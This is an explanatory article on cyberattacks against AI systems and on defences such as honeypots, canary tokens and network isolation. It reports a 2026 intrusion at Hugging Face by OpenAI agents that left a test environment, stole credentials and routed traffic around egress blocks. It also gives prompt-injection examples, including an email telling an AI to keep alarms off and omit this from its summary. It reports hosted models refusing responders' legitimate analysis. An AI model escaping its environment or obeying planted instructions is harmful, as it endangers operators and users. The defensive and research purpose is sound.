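# Cyberattacks on AI systems and their operators in a crisis: traps, network isolation and the loss of control

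## AI systems as targets, and how traps and isolation work

A cyberattack on an AI system is an attempt to steal, alter, misdirect or disable a machine-learning model, or the computers and accounts people use to run it. Most targets today are services that rely on large language models, which are programs that produce text a fragment at a time and increasingly act on it by searching the web, running code or sending messages. An AI operator is the organisation or staff that run such a service, including contractors and hosting companies with access to it. Some operators own their machines, but many rent the model from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and answers customers' requests.

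An AI operator's defences include traps, which use fake machines and fake passwords to catch or stall an intruder, and isolation, which disconnects a system from other networks while it keeps running. Because the attacker's and the operator's commands may travel over the same connection, an operator who cuts it in an emergency may end up with a model that still runs but that nobody can control.

### One request through an AI service

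Suppose an accountant uploads a supplier's invoice to an AI assistant and asks whether the total is right. The request first reaches a gateway, a computer that checks the customer's key (a long password that software sends with each request), counts usage and passes the request on. An attacker who controls the gateway can read what customers send, collect their keys and run up their bills. Even without controlling it, an attacker can block all customers by flooding it with traffic.

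The gateway hands the request to the model server, the program that holds the model in memory and computes the answer. vLLM's *Security*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source model server, lists what a stranger who reaches that program directly can do. The server checks for a key at only some of its web addresses. At the others, anyone can get answers without a key, pause the model for all customers or push changes into it. Large models often run across several machines, which exchange unencrypted messages by default. Customers who share a server also share a cache of recent prompts. Because the server responds faster to a prompt whose opening it has already processed, one customer can time the responses and guess at another's text.

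At start-up, the server loads the model weights from storage. The weights are a file of the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Estimates at the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, while generating text with a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

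To check the invoice, the model may use tools such as a calculator, a web browser or a program that runs code. The invoice may contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material a model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The harm depends on what the tools can reach. In the demonstration code runner that vLLM supports, the container (a walled-off space for running software) has no network isolation by default. Code that the model writes may therefore reach internal services or the cloud provider's metadata address, from which machines commonly collect temporary passwords.

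The service then logs the request and the answer. These logs hold customers' confidential text in one place, and an intruder who can edit them can erase the traces of a break-in.

Staff accounts give access to all of these parts. An engineer's login may open the storage, the logs and the management path. The management path is the connection operators use to command and repair a system, separate from the one customers use. The login may also expose secrets that no single file contains. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind a model, which is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

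### Four meanings of "hacking an AI"

Cyberattacks on AI systems include acts that have little in common. Stealing an AI means copying its weights or the secrets around it. Altering it means changing the model itself, either by overwriting its weights or by poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into its training data. Hijacking leaves the model unchanged but takes over its behaviour through what it reads, such as an invoice. Disabling it means stopping customers from getting answers, whatever the state of the model.

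*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the property the attacker wants to break. Theft violates privacy, outages violate availability, and altering or hijacking a system violates integrity. The taxonomy adds a category called "misuse enablement" for jailbreaking, in which customers hijack a model by talking it out of its own restrictions.

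Altering and hijacking need separate names because they are repaired differently. An altered model stays altered for every customer until someone restores a clean copy, whereas a hijacked model normally recovers once the planted text leaves its input. Recovery doesn't undo what the model did in the meantime, such as sending emails. Vassilev and colleagues attribute hijacking to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which words typed into a web form run as database commands.

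The four acts also give defenders different opportunities to stop them. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, so a thief has to transfer a very large file, and an operator can watch for such transfers or limit them. A slower kind of theft, model extraction, needs no break-in because it reconstructs a model from its answers to many queries. The poisoned invoice is submitted with a paying customer's key, so it passes through a firewall as legitimate traffic. Isolating the system may itself take the service down, which is what some attackers want.

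### Outsiders, insiders and borrowed accounts

An outsider starts with only the access that the public has. An insider has access that the operator granted, and may be an employee, a contractor or a technician at the hosting company. An outsider who has stolen, guessed or bought an insider's credentials is harder to deal with, because their activity looks like the insider's in the logs.

RAND groups 38 ways to gain access to model weights into nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, compromising suppliers and physically breaking in. One category involves people, through bribery, extortion or getting a candidate hired at the target company. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

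Traps and network isolation work better against an outsider using an engineer's password than against the engineer. The outsider has to explore the system and may trigger a trap, while an engineer who helped set the traps knows where they are. Cutting remote access blocks the outsider but does not stop an engineer with physical access to the machine.

### What a crisis changes

A crisis here means a war, an international stand-off or another emergency that threatens many organisations at once. Attackers then have more reason to strike, and may use access they quietly gained beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists geopolitical instability and advanced AI as factors that increase attackers' capability and intent.

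After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Preparing for the long haul* (2022) that long periods of heightened threat raise defenders' risk of burnout, which makes unsafe behaviour and errors more likely. For example, an exhausted engineer could let an attacker in by approving a login request without reading it.

Operators may not be able to get outside help in a crisis. When events in the Middle East raised the level of risk in March 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin told businesses to identify suppliers and cloud providers with infrastructure in the region, in a note to clients titled *NCSC issues warning as Middle East events heighten cyber risk* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency goes further. In a passage quoted by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, it says infrastructure operators should assume that in a conflict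 telecoms, internet links, vendors and service providers will be unreliable and that intruders will already have some access. Vendors and incident responders who can be reached will have other clients to help. This is a serious problem for an AI operator who rents the model, because the inference provider controls the management path and the renter may have only a support number.

An outage also does more harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026), a joint guide with partner agencies, tells infrastructure operators to list the military sites and lifeline services that depend on them and to set a minimum level of supply to maintain. The guide covers operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Applying this advice to AI takes some care, because a pump can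 keep running without an internet connection, whereas a commercial model mostly exists to answer requests over one. RAND notes that this need for constant availability limits how far anyone can isolate the model.

### How traps work

Traps use decoys, which are fake machines, files or credentials with no legitimate use. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypots and language models, points out that ordinary network logs are so large and mixed that a skilled intruder's activity gets lost among everyone else's. Decoys avoid this problem because legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so nearly every contact signals a possible intruder and is worth investigating.

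A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a computer or service and records what an intruder does. An AI operator might build one to resemble a model server. It listens on the network port such servers usually use, offers a model with a tempting name and answers a few requests, while a separate machine stores every command and its source address. A low-interaction honeypot replies from a script, so it takes few resources to run and gives an intruder little to abuse, but a few unexpected commands may reveal that it is fake. High-interaction honeypots are generally real systems. They are more convincing but riskier, because an intruder who takes one over can use it to attack other computers.

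A canary token is a unique fake password, key or link that raises an alert when someone uses it. For example, an operator can create a cloud storage key that gives access to nothing, record which machine it will be on, and leave it in a settings file there. If an intruder finds the key and tries it, the operator gets an alert and, because the key is stored in only one place, can tell which machine it was taken from. Operators often keep keys in settings called environment variables, and in some multi-machine set-ups vLLM copies nearly all of these from the main process to the workers. A canary key stored there would be copied too, so an alert would no longer identify a single machine. The token also doesn't detect a thief who copies the weights without trying the key.

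A tarpit is a trap that wastes an intruder's time and money by responding slowly or endlessly. It may accept a connection and then send one character every few seconds, or serve page after page of links that lead nowhere. Bridges and colleagues give the example of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which generates webs of decoy pages to occupy bots that scrape websites. A tarpit may achieve little against a simple script, which can hold thousands of slow connections open with very little computing power. But an attacker who has a language model choose each step pays for every reply the model reads, so Bridges and colleagues see promise in tarpits that make AI agents more expensive to run.

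### Ways of cutting a connection

A port is a numbered address on a computer where one service accepts connections. Closing it makes that service unreachable. To close a port, the operator can stop the program that listens there or set it to accept connections only from the computer it runs on. *Security Considerations*, part of the documentation for the OpenVINO model server, describes the second method.

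A firewall rule keeps the port open but filters what reaches it, for example by admitting traffic from the gateway's address and dropping everything else. An operator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can write such a rule in seconds. A rule that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop a program inside from making outgoing ones, which is how stolen data usually leaves.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that a break-in at the accounts department does not lead straight to the model weights. Its strength depends on how the zones are separated. Many networks use virtual local area networks (VLANs), which label traffic but still run all of it through the same switches, so anyone who controls a switch can change the labels. The Australian Signals Directorate rates such administrative controls as minimally effective and accepts them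 only as an interim measure.

Physical disconnection removes the cable or radio link, so an attacker can't use a stolen password to restore the connection. The Australian guide distinguishes physical separation, where two networks share no active equipment such as switches, routers or computers, from isolation, which is the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A system can fail at isolation because of a small undocumented dependency, such as a clock signal or a login service on the office network, which operators discover when they disconnect. A disconnected system also misses security updates, and staff start carrying in data on USB sticks, which can infect it. Operators can disconnect links in stages.

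A data diode is a device that lets data pass in only one direction. An outward-pointing diode can send logs to an outside monitoring team while blocking commands from outside. An inward-pointing diode can admit updates while preventing the weights from leaving through it, although a malicious update would still get in. A service that answers customer requests needs traffic in both directions, so it cannot run behind a single diode. Many ordinary protocols also begin with a handshake in which each side confirms that it received the other's message. A badly placed diode blocks that confirmation, and the connection fails.

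### A model server with two ports

A model server might have two ports, one for customers' requests and one that lets the operator's staff pause the model, load new weights or shut the program down. vLLM has an optional port much like the second. It is off by default and has no password check or encryption, so once it is on, anyone who can reach it can do all of those things.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
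|---|---|---|---|
| Close the customer port | New requests, hostile ones included | Management commands, and tasks the model has already begun | All customers lose the service |
| Close the management port | Orders over the network to pause, change or stop the model | Hostile text inside customers' requests | Staff lose the same commands and need another way in |
| Close both | All new connections to either port | Outgoing connections from the model's tools, and anyone at the machine itself | The service and remote control, together |

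A planted instruction might make the model send out confidential files through its email tool. Closing the customer port keeps further instructions out, but the model can keep sending files because the email tool makes its own outgoing connections. Staff can still halt the model through the management port. If they have already closed that port for fear of an intruder, they have to block the outgoing traffic or send someone to the machine, which may be in another company's building in another country.

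Operators seldom have to close a port completely. A firewall rule can admit one administrator's computer to the management port and block everyone else, but anyone who steals that computer gets the same access. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running network management over separate equipment where possible. The same design would let an AI operator cut off the network its customers use without losing control of the model.

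The separation between the ports also has to be complete. In vLLM, some control commands, including the one that pauses the model, can also be sent through the customer port without a key, so closing the management port does not block them. The documentation recommends a reverse proxy, a gateway that forwards only requests to addresses on an approved list.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

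Incident reports can prove that an attack or a botched disconnection happened, and often how, but they are too incomplete to show how common these events are. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. The victim also usually writes the report and chooses what to include.

Controlled experiments can show cause and effect, such as whether a decoy slowed an intruder, because experimenters can run the same task without the decoy. However, the volunteers or test programs may not behave as real attackers would. Decoys in live services attract real attackers, but mostly careless and automated ones. Bridges and colleagues complain of a "data desert" in which researchers have plenty of crude traffic and small user studies, but little in between.

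Official guidance and expert surveys can draw on cases that no one is allowed to publish, but they provide judgements. RAND's feasibility scores, for example, summarise the opinions of 32 interviewees, some of whom disagreed sharply, and do not measure success rates. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, such as the point at which the expected damage from staying connected exceeds the harm from an outage. The model has to assume that an operator in the middle of an attack could estimate both quantities.

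## Reported break-ins and insider acts at AI companies

Outsiders learn about attacks on AI companies mainly from the companies' own notices, which tend to be short. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, is much better documented because both Hugging Face and the company whose models carried out the attack published accounts of it.

### Hugging Face: a malicious dataset

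Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in began when a malicious dataset made one of the programs that open these files run the intruder's code. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out one action after another) running on OpenAI models that had left a test environment.

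Eleven days after the disclosure, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which corrects one point in the first account. The disclosure described two flaws that let the intruder run code, but one of them only let the agents read files. A dataset's settings specify where the worker can find the data, and the agents wrote settings that pointed to the worker's own disk. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the worker checked remote addresses against an approved list but did not check local ones, so it opened its own files and returned their contents, including passwords. The agents used the second flaw to run code. The worker treated one settings field as a template, a text with blanks for the program to fill in, and executed the commands that the agents put in the blanks.

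After that the agents moved mostly by using credentials they found. They collected temporary passwords from the cloud provider's metadata address, which Hugging Face blocked only after the incident. On the evening of Saturday, July 11, they started a container that could read and write its host machine's disk, which gave them full control of that machine. Less than three hours later they used a stolen credential for a shared connector. Years earlier, someone had mistakenly given the connector administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, the agents needed 13 hours to get administrator rights.

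The accounts agree on the main damage but differ on details. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. It says they gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a foothold in another, while Hugging Face wrote of "several" clusters. noze reports that the agents used a stolen key to reach 181 devices on the company's internal network, but Kaspersky interprets 181 as the number of devices registered with that key.

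The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes Hugging Face as stating that these held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking skill. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a more cautious version, that the datasets' "names and files suggest a connection" to the tests. The wording differs, so Hugging Face seems to have edited the sentence after publication. The agents also read an internal database and records of search queries. They had permission to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software matched its expected fingerprints.

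Security staff ended the intrusion on Monday, July 13, by cutting the agents' network access. They closed both dataset flaws and rebuilt the compromised machines, since an intruder with full control of a machine can leave hidden ways back in. They revoked and replaced the credentials they knew the agents had touched and began replacing others as a precaution. The company also called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

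The cluster blocked direct outgoing connections, but the agents got around this by sending their traffic through a relay that a user had published on Hugging Face itself. They ran the rest of the operation through public paste sites and similar services. Such addresses trigger no alarm, noze points out, because they have a good reputation.

### What raised the alarm at each company

Software first alerted Hugging Face to the break-in. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and connections between several of them exposed the attack. Secondary accounts disagree about what happened next. noze concludes from the timeline that the security tools produced signals but nothing combined them in time, while Kaspersky concludes that the signals were combined but the result didn't get anyone's attention. The company's list of repairs fits Kaspersky's account better, because one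 change makes serious alerts page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and the attack ran over a weekend. The disclosure gives no time for the first alert or the first human response.

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble two weeks before the intrusion. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report for OpenAI's side, and on Hugging Face and noze for the other side.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
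|---|---|---|
| June 27 | | A monitoring tool detects a program trying many ports in turn. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | | A second alert follows the failure of an internal software server. Staff find that agents had administrator control of it and take it offline. |
| July 7 | | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 11–13 | The agents break in. Staff cut their access on July 13. | |
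| July 16 | The company publishes its disclosure without knowing whose models were involved. | |
| July 17 | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | | A monitoring tool detects unusual use of internal accounts. Staff see no link to Hugging Face. |
| July 20 | The company confirms that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found. | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and tell Hugging Face. |

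These dates show that two differing accounts of the discovery are both accurate but incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a statement of July 21 that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Reuters story carried by Republic World, cited people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI recognised its part only after Hugging Face had gone public. An internal alert did start the investigation that identified the models, but it came six days after the intrusion had ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Reuters also dated the first contact about the hack to around July 20, which is compatible with a customer's routine enquiry on July 17. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't name any when Reuters asked.

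OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. In June the responders correctly identified the source of the port scans but underestimated its significance, partly because the agents were part of a test in which hacking was the assigned task. An operator that runs such tests has to distinguish permitted attacks from real ones, which an ordinary company watching for intruders doesn't have to do.

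Neither company says a trap led to the discovery, though one might have worked because the agents gathered credentials in bulk. Kaspersky counts 136 keys in one of the stores they opened. An alert from a canary token among those keys would have been easier to interpret than a blocked request. But Hugging Face already had an alert that people didn't act on quickly, so a canary token would have helped only if someone was on call to respond.

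### Hosted models refuse to help the responders

Hugging Face staff then recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents had taken from July 9 to July 13, most of which had led nowhere. Many of the records came from the agents' own logs, on an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that analysts found the rest after reproducing the agents' encryption key. A team that relied on the plain search would not have known to replace the rest.

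There was too much material to read by hand during the emergency, so the staff used leading language models sold as online services. To analyse the attack, they had to submit real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying it out. noze, citing the timeline, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from the American developer Anthropic.

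The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. Agents built on it reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from diversions. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data, including the credentials in it, never left the company's systems.

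This evidence comes from one company, and the disclosure doesn't include the number of requests the providers blocked. Hugging Face also has an interest in the lesson it draws, since open models are its business. However, OpenAI's reaction gives the account some support. It enrolled Hugging Face in its trusted-access programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for cyber defence.

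Such a programme is most useful to a company that joins before an attack. Even then, a company that disconnects its network to contain an intruder may lose access to the provider's hosted model. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a local model in advance, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The advice is easier to follow for a company that already owns suitable hardware, and readers who commented under the disclosure disagreed about how much hardware a smaller victim would need.

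### Fireworks AI: two breaches in a month

Hugging Face could fall back on its own machines, but the more than 10,000 customers of Fireworks AI, an American inference provider, depended on the company to notice a break-in and tell them about it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on October 6. A Bloomberg article, republished by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), reports that someone used internal Fireworks credentials to enter customer accounts. The intruder reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. The secrets matter most for any further attack, because these keys and passwords let one program log in to another, possibly on the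 customer's own systems.

The second intrusion began on October 23, when criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day an intruder went from there to the development machines and ran an unauthorised program on them. This time the losses included internal Fireworks data, invoices, payment histories and more datasets. Bloomberg's figure of tens of thousands of files comes from one unnamed person.

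Fireworks hired the cybersecurity firm Palo Alto Networks to investigate, informed law enforcement, notified the affected customers and began revoking compromised credentials. The investigators attributed the first breach to a known criminal group that works for money. Notion, an office software company that used Fireworks to run open-weight models, received notice on November 2, nine days after the second intrusion. Fireworks did not tell Notion until November 6 that the intruders might have reached customer data. By then Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there.

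These accounts do not establish how the first intruder got the internal credentials, what alerted Fireworks to either breach, or whether the same people were behind both. Fireworks had not named anyone responsible for the second breach. The accounts also do not establish whether the intruders took customers' prompts, which criminals have stolen from other inference providers.

Fireworks describes its breaches as part of a wider series that Google's security researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals use stolen keys to run language models at the victim's expense. Greig quotes Google's incident responders, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day and, at some organisations, $1 million before anyone revoked the access. These attackers want to use the model, and a customer's key lets them do so without copying the model weights.

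### Claude Mythos Preview: a contractor's permissions

News outlets reported in April 2026 that unauthorised users had also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors already had permission to use some of the company's services. The worker used that access, guessed the model's online location, and then let in a small group of colleagues.

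The group made its guess using data stolen in an earlier breach of Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. The stolen data, allegedly about four terabytes, showed how Anthropic named and filed its models. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, a compromised open-source tool, so a flaw in that software indirectly helped the group reach the restricted model.

The group reportedly used Mythos for simple jobs such as building websites, to avoid drawing Anthropic's attention. Tom's Hardware says the breach may also have exposed other unreleased Anthropic models. The article describes people using the model but doesn't claim that they copied its weights. It doesn't cover how Anthropic noticed or what it did in response, and it presents much of the story as allegation. The report of a contractor's improper access is therefore credible, but it is much weaker evidence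 than a finding by a court or an independent investigator.

If the account is right, cutting the model off from the public internet would not have kept the worker out, because the worker's permissions were genuine. Decoys might have worked better, since people who guess an address from a naming pattern are likely to try several, and Anthropic could have put fake models at other addresses that fit the pattern. Nobody has reported whether it did.

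### OpenAI's staff forum in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their technology. The hacker took details of how the company designed its AI systems, but apparently no training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI kept the breach private, and the public learned of it more than a year later from *The New York Times*. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) summarises the newspaper's findings.

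ITPro does not say how the hacker got in or how OpenAI noticed. Executives told the staff and the board about the breach that April. They chose not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without ties to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, argued that a state such as China could have got in the same way. OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro published its article. The forum breach illustrates RAND's concern about know-how leaking through conversation.

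### Insiders: one conviction and two company accounts

The best-established insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Ding had authorised access to the material. According to the indictment, he copied text from internal files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

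According to prosecutors, Google learned in December 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity, finding uploads going back to May 2022. The espionage charge required the jury to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that anyone in China had used the files.

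ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a model in a research project, and that it had dismissed him in August. It denied that its commercial models were affected and called online claims of damage in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. Chinese media reported the following month that the company was suing him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The case against the intern rests on ByteDance's allegations, and the company did not explain in its statement how the interference worked or how staff detected it.

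In May 2025 users noticed that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed the usual review and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions for every conversation. The description of the change as unauthorised comes from xAI itself, which did not name the person responsible or give a motive. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Three months earlier, an xAI executive had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

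Network isolation would have done little to prevent the Grok change, because whoever made it already had access to the management path. Requiring a second person to approve each change addresses that problem more directly. Limits on outgoing traffic are more relevant to Ding's case, because he uploaded the files from inside Google's network. But he uploaded them to Google's own cloud service, where a transfer by a Google employee would not have stood out.

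### What incident reports leave out

Companies that report on their own incidents usually have customers to reassure and may want to avoid a lawsuit. Hugging Face's timeline is more detailed than most and therefore easier to check, but noze observes that it is still the victim's account, without independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved, but it chose the period they would examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

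The choice of period matters because related activity began earlier. In September 2026 Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as May 13. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reported that OpenAI had disclosed the use of one stolen credential on May 13. Researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event and privately notified Hugging Face of the new findings.

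Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the probes in May could have prevented the July intrusion. No one can test that, and there is some reason to doubt it, since OpenAI's staff investigated two further alerts in the weeks after the probes and the intrusion still happened. He and the other researchers stressed that they had no evidence of a breach in May.

Undetected breaches go unreported, so the known cases are skewed towards noisy intruders. The agents at Hugging Face left thousands of failed attempts in the logs. A careful thief who copied one file with a valid password might leave a single entry that looked like ordinary work. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff recognised their own agents' attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after an outside AI safety group had found it. A company that can miss an attack by its own software can presumably also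 miss one by a foreign intelligence service.

The reports also leave out failed attacks, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. If five AI companies announced break-ins in one year, there could have been ten attempts, which would suggest poor defences, or five thousand, which would suggest excellent ones. Hugging Face's log of failed actions doesn't fill this gap, because investigators compiled it only after the attack as a whole had succeeded.

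For the same reason, the lack of any mention of traps in reports of these cases is weak evidence against them. A company whose decoy exposed an intruder on the first day would have little to announce, and might not want to reveal that it uses decoys.

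## Controlled tests of hijacking a model through its inputs and training data

Researchers see every attempt in a controlled test, so they can calculate success rates, which they can't do from incident reports. Most of these tests measure how often attacks succeed through prompt injection, which doesn't require a break-in because the operator's own software delivers the attacker's text to the model.

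### A supplier's email during an outage

Suppose the cooling fails at a data centre. The staff ask an AI assistant, which is allowed to change settings such as fan speeds and alarm limits, to read the suppliers' emails and keep the servers running. One email, apparently from the cooling contractor, gives a repair time. Further down, it contains a request for any AI system reading it to keep the temperature alarms off until the repair is over.

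The assistant's software combines the operator's standing instructions, the staff's request, the email and descriptions of the tools. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. The software can put labels around the email to mark it as data, and developers can train models to ignore orders inside such labels. But the labels are tokens too, and they only make the model less likely to follow the planted sentence. If the model outputs a command to switch off the alarms, the software runs it, because the assistant has permission to give that command.

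The attacker has stolen no password, and the log shows a settings change from an authorised account. The staff may not learn of the change from the assistant either, because its summary can mention the repair time and leave out the alarms. An outage also gives the attacker a good disguise, as real suppliers do ask for unusual changes during one. (An attacker's own AI agents have the same weakness, so defenders can plant text for them as well.)

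### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with support from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user.

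About 3.2% of attempts worked. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four trial scenarios, contestants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace against every model, so the contestants didn't run out of ideas during the contest.

They had advantages that an outsider writing to a real company would lack. They could read the whole conversation that preceded the planted text, knew exactly which command they wanted the model to issue, and could see its response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test an attacker who sends a series of emails and adapts each one to the last reply.

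Gray Swan also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore benefit from practising on the one that is hardest to attack. One family of nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

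### Results for 2026 models

The competition tested models from 2025. The main evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish when they release a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to Gray Swan's competition. Anthropic also tested the model against adaptive attackers, chiefly Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error and had 200 tries at each scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a larger fixed set from Gray Swan.

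| Model and test | One try | Many tries | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 tries | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 tries | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,810 attacks | Not given | 27.0% within 15 tries | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, same 1,810 attacks | Not given | 8.5% within 15 tries | No |
| Claude Opus 5 writing code | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 tries | Only against earlier models |
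| Claude Opus 5 controlling a screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 tries | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 in a web browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 tries | Yes, according to Anthropic |

The table's results for Opus 5 and Astra are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as hard to hijack. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both fixed tests and did worse on OpenAI's, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty. Anthropic also ran its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

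The safeguards in the browser test were a filter that looks for planted instructions in incoming text and another that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. With both on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, which suggests that the filters did more than the improvement in the model. The incoming filter alone was less effective against Shade. It cut the number of coding scenarios in which an attack worked from 13 to 4, but the one vulnerable screen-control scenario remained vulnerable.

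OpenAI also attacks its models with GPT-Red, a model trained to send a prompt, observe the response and try again. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and on 3.77% of indirect ones, which arrive in material such as emails. The indirect figure fell to 0.21% for Astra. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training as well as in testing, so a low failure rate partly shows that the model has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

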